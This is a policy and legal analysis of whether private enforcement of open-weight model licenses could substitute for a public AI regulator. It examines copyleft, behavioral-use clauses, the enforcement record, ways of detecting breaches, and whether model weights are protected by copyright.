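# Can Private License Enforcement Substitute for a Regulator of Frontier AI Models?

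## What is private license enforcement, and what would it have to replace?

In private license enforcement, the holder of rights in a work, or a foundation acting for the holder, looks for people who break the license terms, asks them to comply and sues if they refuse. Free-software groups have worked this way for many years. Several writers have proposed the same method for artificial intelligence. Developers who give their models away would attach safety terms, and a private enforcer would make the recipients keep them. If that worked well enough, it might do the job of a regulator, a public authority that draws its powers from statute.

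The proposals matter most for open-weight models, which are models whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates "open-weight" from "open-source" because most developers who release weights don't release their training code and data. According to the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, open-source software usually comes under a handful of standard licenses that grant broad rights, while open weights often come with custom terms on commercial use, redistribution and acceptable uses. The licensor is the developer or other rights holder that releases the model. A deployer is anyone who runs it, modified or not, in a product, a service or their own work.

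### Why nobody can switch off a downloaded copy

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, so it can watch how customers use the model, close an account, or fix a flaw for everyone at once. Downloaded weights are on somebody else's machine and work without any connection to the developer. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which puts off many casual users, but as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts it, open weights have "no undo button". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that anyone who kept a copy, or who finds one on another site, can continue to use the model, and that the developer cannot make users install a fix.

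The deployer can also change the file. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can remove a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small, harmless-looking changes, and standard tests often missed the damage. If a license required deployers to keep the safeguards, some would therefore breach it without knowing it.

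This matters largely because open models are strong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a matter of shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

### Permission, promise and statute

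A statute applies to people whether or not they agreed to it. A license is a permission, and it matters only to people who need that permission or who promised something in return for it. These are different groups, the first covered by copyright law and the second by contract law.

In *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, enforced a software license as a contract even though it assumed that copyright did not cover the data being sold. ProCD had compiled a database from more than 3,000 telephone directories and sold it on disc. Consumers paid about $150 for a version whose license barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and resold the listings online. The court held him to the license because the software had shown him the terms on screen and would not let him proceed until he indicated acceptance.

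The judges then considered, as an aside, someone who finds a copy of the disc on the street. The license would not bind the finder, because contracts generally bind only their parties and "strangers may do as they please". Copyright would bind the finder, since "a copyright is a right against the world", but it covered only the search program on the disc, not the listings. Model weights might be protected like the program or unprotected like the listings. Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent and think protection is less likely for weights than for source code, because copyright requires a human author.

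Copyright has a second limit, even for works it plainly protects, because it governs copying, adapting and distributing a work but not merely using it. The advocacy group Public Knowledge's *License to copy vs license to use* contrasts two US licensors. Jacobsen, a programmer, let people copy and modify his software if they met his conditions. Blizzard, a games company, let customers play its game. On Public Knowledge's reading, a player who breaks Blizzard's terms may violate an agreement but infringes no copyright. Blizzard argued that its license did grant a right to copy. US lawyers call a license term a condition if it limits the copyright permission itself, so breaching it can be infringement. They call it a covenant if it is a promise that the licensor can enforce only as contract. The distinction matters a great deal for AI safety terms, because most of them concern what a deployer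 does with a model after copying it.

Contract law can govern how something is used, but it requires an agreement. Chae and colleagues observe that US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that are only linked from a web page, where the user had no real notice of them.

Free-software lawyers have long disagreed about whether a license is only a permission or also a contract. Eben Moglen, who enforced the best-known free-software license for the Free Software Foundation, defined a license as a one-sided permission to use someone else's property. An article on LWN illustrates his view with a pond owner who grants a license by letting someone fish, but makes a contract by asking for half the catch in return, and can then sue for any fish owed. *A licence or a contract*, a post on the legal blog TechnoLlama, dismisses the distinction as artificial. Whoever is right about free software,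 AI safety terms look more like a contract, at least where the deployer must report incidents or pay money to a foundation.

### How terms travel down a chain

Copyleft is a licensing method that lets everyone use, change and redistribute a work, provided that they pass on the same freedoms and terms when they redistribute it. According to the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?*, the author first claims copyright and then licenses the work on those terms. Without the copyright claim, a middleman could strip the freedoms from the program and sell the result as a closed product.

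The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known license of this kind, requires distributors to supply source code. Under its third version, every recipient automatically receives a license from the original licensors, however many times the copy has been passed on. This allows the licensors to license people they have never dealt with.

The GPL does not restrict how people use a program, though, which is what an AI safety license is mainly meant to control. Nobody has to accept the GPL merely to receive or run a program. Its duties begin when someone modifies the program or passes it on. A sister license, the Affero GPL, goes somewhat further and requires those who offer a modified program to the public as an online service to release their source code. It also places no limits on the purposes the program can be used for.

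A safety license uses the same chain to pass on different terms. Its behavioral-use clauses forbid named uses or require certain conduct from the deployer, and its flow-down clause requires anyone who passes on the model to impose the same terms on the next recipient. Some model licenses already have both. However, someone who passes on the model may drop the terms. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists, as one example of license conflict, a model under a Responsible AI License (one of a family of licenses with behavioral-use clauses) whose modified version carries a different license without the restrictions.

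### The viral license proposal

The idea of borrowing the GPL's chain for safety appears in an Effective Altruism Forum post by Vendrov and Kozak, *A Viral License for AI Safety*. They start from the fact that AI research is cumulative. Most projects build on existing code and, increasingly, on existing models, nearly all of it under permissive licenses that ask for very little. If most research instead circulated under a license that spread safety duties to everything built on it, the first artificial general intelligence would be more likely to follow those duties. The post offers a menu of possible clauses:

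- Anyone who builds on the code or models publishes the results under the same license or a stricter one.
- A company that reaches a certain degree of success gives away part of its earnings, to the world at large or to safety organizations.
- A developer stops competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to general intelligence and helps it, a commitment that OpenAI's charter already contained.
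- Developers accept some form of external audit.
- Before releasing a model, a developer shows it to an outside safety researcher, or gives the community a week's warning with a description but without the code or weights.
- Developers follow a fixed list of good practices, such as red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its flaws.

Vendrov and Kozak would add broad principles, such as privacy and human rights, to the license but keep them separate from the enforceable clauses. They concede that promising to follow principles is easy. Because many safety measures do not exist yet, they also consider a term that would place all earlier releases under the newest version of the license.

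They suggest that a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy judge violations, with courts as the last resort. The committee could maintain an automated benchmark and run new code against it, so it wouldn't have to decide each case by hand. A benchmark could plausibly show whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, but it could not show how a deployer uses the model, which is what many behavioral-use clauses cover.

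Vendrov and Kozak find the ordinary legal remedies for license violations "quite compelling" and point to companies that courts forced to comply with the GPL. They add community pressure, modeled on international agreements that changed behavior without legal force. For a drastic violation, they suggest suspending publication of all work that builds on the licensed code and models, possibly by every participant. This last sanction seems badly aimed, because compliant members would lose their publications while the violator kept a working copy.

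The post acknowledges several limits. Lawsuits would not deter actors beyond the legal system's reach, such as states. Audits are hard to require when no organization exists to carry them out, and full transparency could help malicious actors. An automatic-update term might put off so many people that the license became impractical. The post also leaves open whether licenses would deter friendly actors but not malicious ones.

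One reader argued that the GPL's history is evidence against this approach, because large companies avoid GPL software and write their own replacements. The reply was that the GPL threatens a company's ability to have proprietary software at all, whereas most of the safety clauses would add only a small overhead. That reply is fair for red-teaming, but much less convincing for a clause that requires a company to give away earnings or end its main project. Another reader doubted that anyone could make the broad principles clear enough for a company lawyer to tell whether the company was obeying them.

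Vendrov and Kozak called for an organization with the money to sue but did not design one. Cason Schmit and Jennifer Wagner sketched such a body in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). Under their scheme, Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement, many licensors would pool their enforcement rights in one "quasi-governmental" body. It would fine offenders, issue guidance, reward whistleblowers and announce recalls of harmful models. Schmit and Wagner call it a "troll for good", by analogy with patent trolls, which are firms that buy patents in order to sue.

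### Six jobs of a regulator

Whether such a body could replace a regulator depends on what regulators are for. Six functions serve as the yardstick.

1. Setting rules. A regulator makes or applies rules that cover a whole field. Each licensor writes its own, and Chae and colleagues relay the criticism that the results are fragmented and that private companies are setting norms for everyone else.
2. Binding everyone. Public rules apply to people who never agreed to them, including developers who would rather attach no safety terms. A deployer who dislikes one model's license can pick another model.
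3. Obtaining information. A regulator can demand facts that a company would prefer to keep to itself. Licensors of open weights often have no practical way to monitor or detect what happens downstream.
4. Inspecting. Someone has to examine systems and records and check that the reports are true. Vendrov and Kozak themselves list a regulatory body among the possible auditors.
5. Punishing. The penalty has to cost more than the violation gains, and the violator has to expect it.
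6. Stopping a dangerous activity, if possible before it does harm. Schmit and Wagner's recalls would belong here, but a recall of open weights is an announcement, and the copies stay where they are.

Regulators do not perform all six perfectly. For example, they cannot retrieve a downloaded file either. This report therefore compares licensing with what a regulator can realistically do, which is still a harder test than most advocates of licensing set themselves. Schmit and Wagner present their scheme as a complement to government regulation. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) likewise finds Responsible AI Licenses insufficient on their own and recommends them as an addition to wider oversight.

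### One license, four deployers

A hypothetical license helps illustrate the legal questions. It requires the deployer to keep the model's safeguards in place, avoid a list of forbidden uses, report serious incidents, and pass the same terms on to anyone who receives the model or a version of it. For each breach, the deployer owes $1 million to a foundation that acts as the private enforcer. Lawyers call a sum that a contract fixes in advance for a breach "liquidated damages", and US courts may refuse to enforce it if they consider it a penalty.

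The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accepts that users can trivially disable the safeguards that come with open weights, but still finds them useful against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as something other developers can build into their products. A license that requires users to keep these safeguards could help ensure that companies with no wish to cause harm leave them on.

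Four deployers run the model.

Deployer A is a US company that downloaded the weights from the licensor's site and clicked "accept". Its position is close to Zeidenberg's, and the licensor's contract claim is strongest against this deployer.

Deployer B is also a US company, but it downloaded its copy from a mirror site, a third party's duplicate of the download page, without clicking to accept any terms. B is like the person who found the disc on the street. If copyright does not protect the weights, it is hard to see what binds B to the terms.

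Deployer C is a foreign company that runs a modified version of the model. Someone who passed the model along may have left out the restrictions before it reached C, and a US judgment may have little effect where C keeps its staff and money.

Deployer D is an anonymous user with a copy of the weights on a private machine. D may be breaking every term of the license, but the foundation doesn't know whom to name in a complaint and probably doesn't know that D exists.

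## What do open-weight licenses ask of deployers, and has anyone enforced them?

Real open-weight licenses contain some of the duties in the hypothetical license, such as avoiding forbidden uses and passing the terms on. Many also contain duties that have little to do with safety. Some of these protect the licensor's revenue, such as requiring large companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and others only require credit for the model. A licensor could therefore enforce its commercial terms vigorously without making anyone safer.

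### What deployers may not do

Open RAIL-M, a Responsible AI License, is an early template for safety terms. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, adapted it from the license for its own language model. Open RAIL-M lists 13 forbidden uses. The first is anything that breaks the law, and several others, such as harming minors, are illegal almost everywhere. It also bars deployers from uses that are often legal, such as giving medical advice, helping police predict who will commit a crime, and publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine produced it.

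Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires deployers to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which it makes part of the contract. The policy forbids, among other things, using the model for weapons, malware, fraud, harassment or the operation of critical infrastructure. It also requires deployers to tell end users about any known dangers of their AI system, and bars them from intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. This last rule comes close to the hypothetical license's duty to keep the safeguards, but because of the word "intentionally", the ban probably doesn't cover users who weaken a model's safety training by accident.

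The Chinese company Moonshot AI released *Kimi-K3*, a very large model, in July 2026 under a license whose only rule about conduct is that use of the model must comply with applicable law. The rule could give Moonshot a claim against a user who breaks the law, but it sets no new standard of behavior.

None of these three licenses requires a deployer to report incidents, let the licensor inspect anything, or pay a fixed sum for a breach. Meta's policy asks people to report violations by email but does not require it. BigScience requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of its model. It also reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", though the right to do so remotely means little for a downloaded copy.

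The licenses also differ in what happens after a breach. If a deployer breaks any term, Meta may terminate the license, and the deployer must then delete the model. BigScience grants an "irrevocable" copyright license, subject to its conditions, and no clause expressly ends it when somebody uses the model for a forbidden purpose.

### Passing the terms on

Open RAIL-M's flow-down clause requires anyone who distributes the model to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs it, notify later users of them, and provide a copy of the license. Distribution includes offering the model as an online service, so a hosting company must bind its customers too. The clause also covers models trained on the original's output to imitate it. Distributors can change other terms as long as they keep the restrictions. The license from BigCode, a related project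 for code-writing models, is looser and allows similar restrictions that accomplish the same purpose. This gives developers more freedom to write their own terms, but makes it easier to dispute whether those terms comply.

*Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023), a lawyer's critique of the license, finds it unclear who must act when a downstream user breaks the rules. Mitchell points out that the license obliges distributors to make the restrictions enforceable, but not to enforce them. Suppose a company improves a BigScience model and a customer uses the improved version to harass someone. Mitchell could not tell from the text whether the victim or BigScience could sue the customer, whether the company had to, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. The license also says that distributors "shall require" their users to comply. That could mean calling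 out violators, threatening them or taking them to court, and Mitchell could argue it both ways.

These gaps would hinder a foundation that wanted to police the license, but better drafting could close some of them. Mitchell sketches a stronger license that would require downstream developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations up the chain, and would let the people harmed enforce the restrictions too. Such clauses might deter some misuse before anyone sent a legal letter, but it is unclear whether courts would accept them.

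Meta's simpler flow-down clause requires a company that distributes Llama, or a product containing it, to supply a copy of the license. The use policy also forbids a deployer to "allow others to use" the model for prohibited purposes, so a company that knowingly serves a fraudster would itself seem to be in breach.

### Commercial and attribution duties

Commercial terms are usually much easier to apply than safety terms because they depend on revenue or user numbers. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects unusual model licenses on a personal blog, quotes the clauses that Moonshot and Mistral added to the permissive MIT license. The table compares them with Meta's terms and the newer Kimi K3 license.

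| Model | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Anyone who distributes it or a product containing it | Display "Built with Llama" |
| Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | Request a license, which Meta may refuse |
| Kimi K2.5 | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display "Kimi K2.5" |
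| Kimi K3 | Commercial products above the same thresholds | Display "Kimi K3" |
| Kimi K3 | Model-hosting businesses with over $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | Sign a separate agreement before any commercial use |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | No rights under the license |

Meta's threshold affects only a few very large companies, and Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) already had the same one. Moonshot's hosting threshold covers far more companies because it counts all the revenue of a business and its affiliates, not just what they earn from the model. *Kimi's Tightrope*, an article in the newsletter Interconnected, calls the figure "comically low" and says almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Moonshot's license exempts purely internal use, access through its certified partners, and products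 that confine the model to particular features.

The new term evidently didn't deter every host. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Some may have been small enough to be exempt from the requirement, and others may have signed.

The hosting agreement serves a commercial purpose, but it could also be useful for safety. It gives the licensor a negotiated contract with a known company that serves the model to many others, and that contract can include duties that the public license lacks. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them to build competing models, a rule that is absent from the public K3 license. A licensor could similarly use a hosting agreement to require hosts to keep safeguards on or report serious incidents, although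 those terms would not reach a deployer with enough computing power to run the weights privately.

### Permissive releases

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses let people do almost anything with a model if they keep the required notices when passing it on. A private enforcer could therefore sue over a missing notice but not over a dangerous use. Publishing a use policy next to an Apache license is not a reliable fix. Chae and colleagues argue that the license leaves no room for such limits because it grants broad rights, does not require anyone to accept it, and lists every condition for redistribution. Alibaba's Qwen models have this problem, since most carry the Apache license while a usage policy on Alibaba's website restricts their use.

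OpenMDW, a newer permissive license, is tailored to AI models but doesn't add safety terms either. The Linux Foundation developed it with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others, and released version 1.1 in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, it covers copyright, patent, database and trade-secret rights in one file, so a publisher doesn't need separate licenses for weights, code and data.

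Dolan (2026), writing for the Linux Foundation in *For Approval*, explained that OpenMDW's only condition is to keep the notices, and that users lose the license only if they sue over a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright. During the Open Source Initiative's review of the license in August 2026, the lawyer Pamela Chestek objected that a programmer would have to give up the model in order to sue its publisher, even if the publisher had deliberately violated the programmer's own license. Dolan replied that the programmer could still seek every remedy and would hardly want to keep using a model that allegedly infringed their work. Either way, OpenMDW's only termination clause protects publishers from lawsuits and does nothing to control deployers.

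### How common each type is

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They found permissive licenses on 61.4%, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Another 17.8% had custom licenses with use policies, including various Responsible AI Licenses and the licenses for Llama and some DeepSeek models. Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the sample, had a separate use policy, which brings the share with any use policy to 21.2%. That total excludes the Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, because their model cards and licenses don't refer to Alibaba's policy. Fifteen percent of the sample had no explicit license.

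*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger group, about 1.7 million models on the same site. Only about 650,000 had a license. Open-source licenses accounted for 61.5% and licenses with behavioral-use clauses for 12.1%.

The two figures of about 61% have different denominators. McDuff and colleagues' percentages only make sense as shares of the licensed models, whereas Chae and colleagues divide by all 500 models in their sample. Among the 425 licensed models in Chae and colleagues' sample, about 72% had permissive licenses and 25% had a use policy. Use restrictions seem to be about twice as common among popular models as on the site as a whole, which fits McDuff and colleagues' observation that major developers helped drive the adoption of these restrictions.

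Downloads are also a crude measure of influence, because a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a hobbyist's script downloads another model every night. TechTarget reports that in a May 2026 survey of more prominent models, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk placed half of 40 non-closed models in a "weights available" category, where use restrictions may apply. The safest conclusion is that most open-weight releases contain no safety terms to enforce, but a substantial minority of the important ones do.

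Even where developers choose safety terms, they don't always choose the ones that would matter most in a catastrophe. McDuff and colleagues ran a public website that let developers assemble a Responsible AI License from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses. People used it to create 308 licenses over 14 months. Clauses on deception, lawbreaking and malware were the most popular, and clauses on activities that risk death or bodily harm were the least popular. McDuff and colleagues suspect developers found it hard to imagine a text generator injuring anyone.

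### Which way developers are moving

McDuff and colleagues describe the adoption of behavioral-use licenses as growing, and the absolute number may well be. But they also cite earlier work in which the share of such licenses rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months after mid-2022. Their own figure is 12.1%, which would be a decline if the counts are comparable, though that is far from certain.

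Several prominent developers have moved away from safety terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released the later R1 under the MIT license. Nvidia replaced its custom license language with OpenMDW. Meta, which did more than almost any other developer to popularize use policies, released a new model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The publisher of Dolma, a training dataset, also dropped a license with behavioral restrictions, which allowed a family of models trained on the data to be released under Apache 2.0.

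Stable Diffusion's developers first used behavioral restrictions for the image generator, then switched to an open-source license, and then returned to a Responsible AI License. Gemma still had its separate use policy in Chae and colleagues' sample from January 2026.

Moonshot and Mistral have moved toward stricter terms, but for commercial reasons. In 2025 Moonshot only required very large products to display the name of its K2 model. A year later it wanted an agreement with nearly every sizable hosting company, but did not add a list of forbidden uses. Of these examples, only Stable Diffusion's return to its earlier license tightened the safety terms.

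This is partly because custom terms put customers off. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that elaborate use restrictions may be well intended but are hard to interpret and create legal risks that a standard open-source license does not. A developer who wants wide adoption therefore has a reason to drop them.

### The enforcement record

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (December 2024), Henderson and Lemley found that no developer of open or closed models had tried to enforce such terms by seeking money or an injunction. The only enforcement they found was account suspensions by some platforms. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described behavioral-use clauses as untested in court.

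Stable Diffusion's license forbids using the model to harass or defame people, but many users have made sexual images of real people without their consent. Henderson and Lemley consider these users a perfect test case for enforcing the license, yet no licensor sued them. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make such images. The complaint, filed in a California state court, sought an injunction and civil penalties under the state's unfair-competition statute, a claim that did not depend on the models' licenses.

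Henderson and Lemley think the weakness of developers' legal claims, largely because copyright may not protect model weights, has been a bigger obstacle to suing than cost. Many of the developers are among the largest companies in the world, some lawyers would probably take the worst cases for free, and a winning side might recover its fees. Another, simpler explanation is that a developer that gives a model away has little to gain from suing its users, and a lawsuit could frighten off the law-abiding ones. A foundation created solely to enforce licenses would solve that problem, but its legal claims would be just as doubtful.

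The licenses may have an effect even without lawsuits. Mitchell thinks a credible threat can work "surprisingly well" on people who read the terms and have something to lose. Warning letters and private settlements also leave few public traces. The most instructive episode on record ended without any known lawsuit and concerned credit for a model rather than safety.

On March 19, 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Beyond the source code*, reports that an independent developer found the connection within hours in responses from Cursor's servers. A Cursor co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed the base model. Moonshot described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership", and the public record suggests that the companies resolved the matter between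 themselves.

Yuskeselieva takes no position on whether Cursor broke the license. K2.5's terms require a commercial product to display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Cursor had only about one million daily users, so whether it had to display the name would have depended on its product's revenue and on what Moonshot had agreed to separately.

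Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, and Cursor's customers saw only the finished coding tool. Neither Cursor nor its customers needed to download the weights or open the license file. Open RAIL-M tries to address this by treating hosted access as distribution, but K2.5's modified MIT license has no equivalent clause.

Public embarrassment worked quickly here, but the conditions were unusually good: the product was famous, an outsider was curious, Cursor had left a name in its technical data, and it could satisfy its duty by admitting the truth. A company that used a model to screen out disabled job applicants would leave no comparable clue.

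### How anyone would notice a breach

To show that someone broke a behavioral-use clause, an enforcer usually must establish which model they ran and what they did with it. Most available tools help only with identifying the model. McDuff and colleagues note, for example, that automated scanners can find licensed code inside a product but are much worse at revealing how people use it. They conclude that tools for tracking compliance with these licenses are "severely lacking".

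License violations are easiest to find in public products. An investigator can read the product's documentation, examine its responses, as the developer did with Cursor, and test whether it produces forbidden content. Outsiders can do none of this when a company runs a model only for its own staff. Open RAIL-M forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, but a person who receives a letter refusing a benefit cannot see whether a model made the decision, or which model.

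Hosting sites make it possible to check many releases at once. Yuskeselieva reports a February 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues that traced 124,278 chains from datasets through models to applications on Hugging Face and GitHub. Of the models with a permissive label, 95.8% lacked the license text that those licenses require. Only 5.75% of applications preserved a model's notices properly. Another study by Jewitt and colleagues found that restrictive terms disappeared in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application. Including a text file is about the easiest duty a license can impose, so these figures are a reason to doubt that deployers will carry out expensive safety duties unprompted.

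Hugging Face's design may contribute to some of these failures. The site encourages developers to choose a license label, whereas developers on GitHub customarily include the license file itself. A separate audit that Yuskeselieva cites found much higher compliance on GitHub. Hosting sites could therefore improve compliance by requiring the file or by checking whether a modified model's license is compatible with the original's. Chae and colleagues also propose that sites make users acknowledge safety information before downloading, collect reports of misuse, and remove models that repeatedly turn up in documented abuse. None of these measures would cover a deployer who modifies a downloaded model and never publishes the result.

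Model fingerprinting tests whether one model derives from another by comparing their responses or looking for distinctive traits in the suspect model. It can work even if the deployer has renamed the model and removed every notice. Yuskeselieva cites a test by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, presented in 2025, that needs only the access an ordinary online customer has. On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of its positive results were correct.

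A test that is precise on a benchmark may not be as precise in a broad search for violators. Suppose a test catches 90% of derived models and wrongly flags 10% of unrelated ones. If half the models it examines are derived, 90% of its positive results are right. But if an enforcer runs it on 1,000 products of which only 50 are derived, it will flag 45 of them correctly and 95 others wrongly. A fingerprint match is a good reason to investigate a company, but it would be a risky basis for a lawsuit by itself. An enforcer also has to query the suspect model, so it can't test most private uses.

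Output watermarks, which are hidden patterns in generated text or images, can link a model to a particular use. If a watermarked image turned up in a harassment campaign, an enforcer would know which model had probably made it, but not who had run the model. However, deployers of open-weight models control the software, so they can skip the watermark if the software adds it during generation. A developer can try to build the watermark into the weights, but further training might weaken it. Outsiders also can't check for a watermark in a document that never leaves the deployer's computer.

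Victims can report harm, but they seldom know which model was involved. Meta's address for reports about Llama is a start. McDuff and colleagues suggest public forums where people could report suspected violations and have someone pursue them, which might especially help small developers who can't do their own monitoring. A foundation could run such a forum for many licensors at once. Reports from employees would also be valuable, since they may be the only people who know what a company does internally. But complaints will tend to miss harms that nobody has noticed yet, such as someone using a private copy to plan an attack.

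An auditor with access to the deployer's systems and records could answer both questions directly. A future license could include a right to audit, and a large company that had signed the agreement might cooperate, but an anonymous user such as Deployer D would not.

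## Are model weights protected by copyright?

No known court decision in any country settles whether a developer holds copyright in a model's weights. Meta came close to raising the question in 2023, when it sent takedown notices to people hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. The notices relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

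Downloading a model means copying it. If copyright covers the weights, Deployer B needed permission to copy them from the mirror site, and it could not defend itself by saying that it never agreed to the license. Deployer C could also be liable, even if the modified version it received came without any restrictions, because the middleman could not pass on a broader permission than it had, and under US law a company can infringe copyright without knowing it. If copyright does not cover the weights, the licensor needs some other claim.

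### Which duties could copyright enforce?

Even with a valid copyright, a licensor could not treat every breach of a license term as infringement. A breach can be infringement only if the term is a condition of the permission, a distinction two US appeals courts have made in cases about ordinary software.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen's open-source license let anyone copy and change the files "provided that" they met certain terms, such as marking their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied files into a commercial product without crediting the authors or describing what it had altered. The trial judge thought Jacobsen had, at most, a contract claim. The Federal Circuit disagreed, reading "provided that" as creating conditions, so a company that copied the files without meeting them had copied without permission.

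*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned Glider, a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically. Blizzard's terms banned bots, and it argued that players who used one infringed its copyright because their computers copied the game into memory while they were breaking the terms. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, rejected this argument. It held that breaking a license term is infringement only if the breach is linked to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any behavior it disliked into infringement by making the license conditional on avoiding it. Glider neither copied nor altered the game, so the ban on bots was a covenant (a contractual promise) rather than a condition of the license.

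If copyright covers the weights in the hypothetical license, the duty to pass on the same terms is the best candidate for a condition, since it governs distribution and closely resembles Jacobsen's terms. The duty to keep safeguards in place would be partly a condition. A deployer who fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests has made a modified version, and a license can permit some modifications and not others. But a deployer who switches off a separate content filter, or gets around a refusal with a clever prompt, has not changed the weights and is in much the same position as a player who uses a bot.

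Copyright gives the least support to the list of forbidden uses. Using a model to write fraudulent emails copies its weights into memory, but playing Blizzard's game also copied the game into memory. Reporting incidents has no obvious connection to copying either. The Ninth Circuit suggested that failing to pay for a license might be infringement, because payment is so central to commercial licensing. That exception probably would not cover the foundation's $1 million payments, which are owed for breaking other terms rather than for the license itself.

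Copyright would therefore be most useful for controlling how a model spreads and changes, and least useful against misuse, which behavioral-use clauses are mainly meant to prevent. It would still give the licensor some leverage over users. Deployer B would have to say either that it had accepted the license, including its promises, or that it had downloaded the weights without permission, and most companies would prefer to say they had accepted the license.

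### The case that nobody wrote the weights

All of this assumes that copyright protects model weights, and it may not. Henderson and Lemley think US copyright law probably does not protect weights in most cases, for two reasons.

One reason to doubt that copyright protects model weights is that it requires a human author. The weights start as random numbers, and a program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its data better. People choose the data and the method, but not the individual values of the weights, which number in the billions in a large model. Henderson and Lemley compare this to the US Copyright Office's treatment of prompts. In its 2023 guidance, the Office likened a prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist" and reasoned that a person who asks for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare is not its author, because that person has not chosen the rhymes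 or the words in each line. A developer who gathers data reflecting some political viewpoint, and trains a model until it tends to express that viewpoint, has arguably given instructions at least as abstract.

The other argument against copyright protection is that weights are functional. The US Copyright Act, 17 U.S.C. § 102(b), denies protection to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", however it is described. Courts have applied this rule to the purely functional parts of software. Weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, and nobody reads them for their expression.

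The requirement of a human author has become firmer since Henderson and Lemley wrote. The Copyright Office refused to register an image for which Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his machine as the only author. A federal trial court upheld the refusal in 2023, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. affirmed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. In January 2025, the Copyright Office also issued a report on how much human authorship is required for copyright protection, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* notes. The Office kept to its view that prompts alone are generally not enough.

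*Thaler v. Perlmutter* does not settle whether weights are protected, though. Thaler's application disclaimed any human authorship. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, which is exactly what a model developer would argue, but the appeals court refused to consider this because he had not raised it in time. The Copyright Office's guidance likewise concerns what people make with AI models, not the models themselves. American developers would probably have to put the question to the Office first, because the owner of a US work must apply to register it before suing. If the Office refuses, the owner can still sue.

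### How good are the replies?

Developers can point out that copyright already protects unreadable strings of numbers. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Being unreadable therefore does not by itself make weights unprotectable. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code comes from a program called a compiler, which translates source code that a programmer wrote. This distinction seems right, because a compiler carries the programmer's expression into another form, whereas training does not translate a human-written text into weights. Two training runs with the same code and data can also produce quite different weights, because training is partly random.

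A stronger argument for copyright protection is that developers make creative choices. They select and clean data, write example conversations, decide which answers the model should imitate, and may spend months shaping its personality. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1884, when a company that had copied a photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. The Court protected the photograph because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and lighting.

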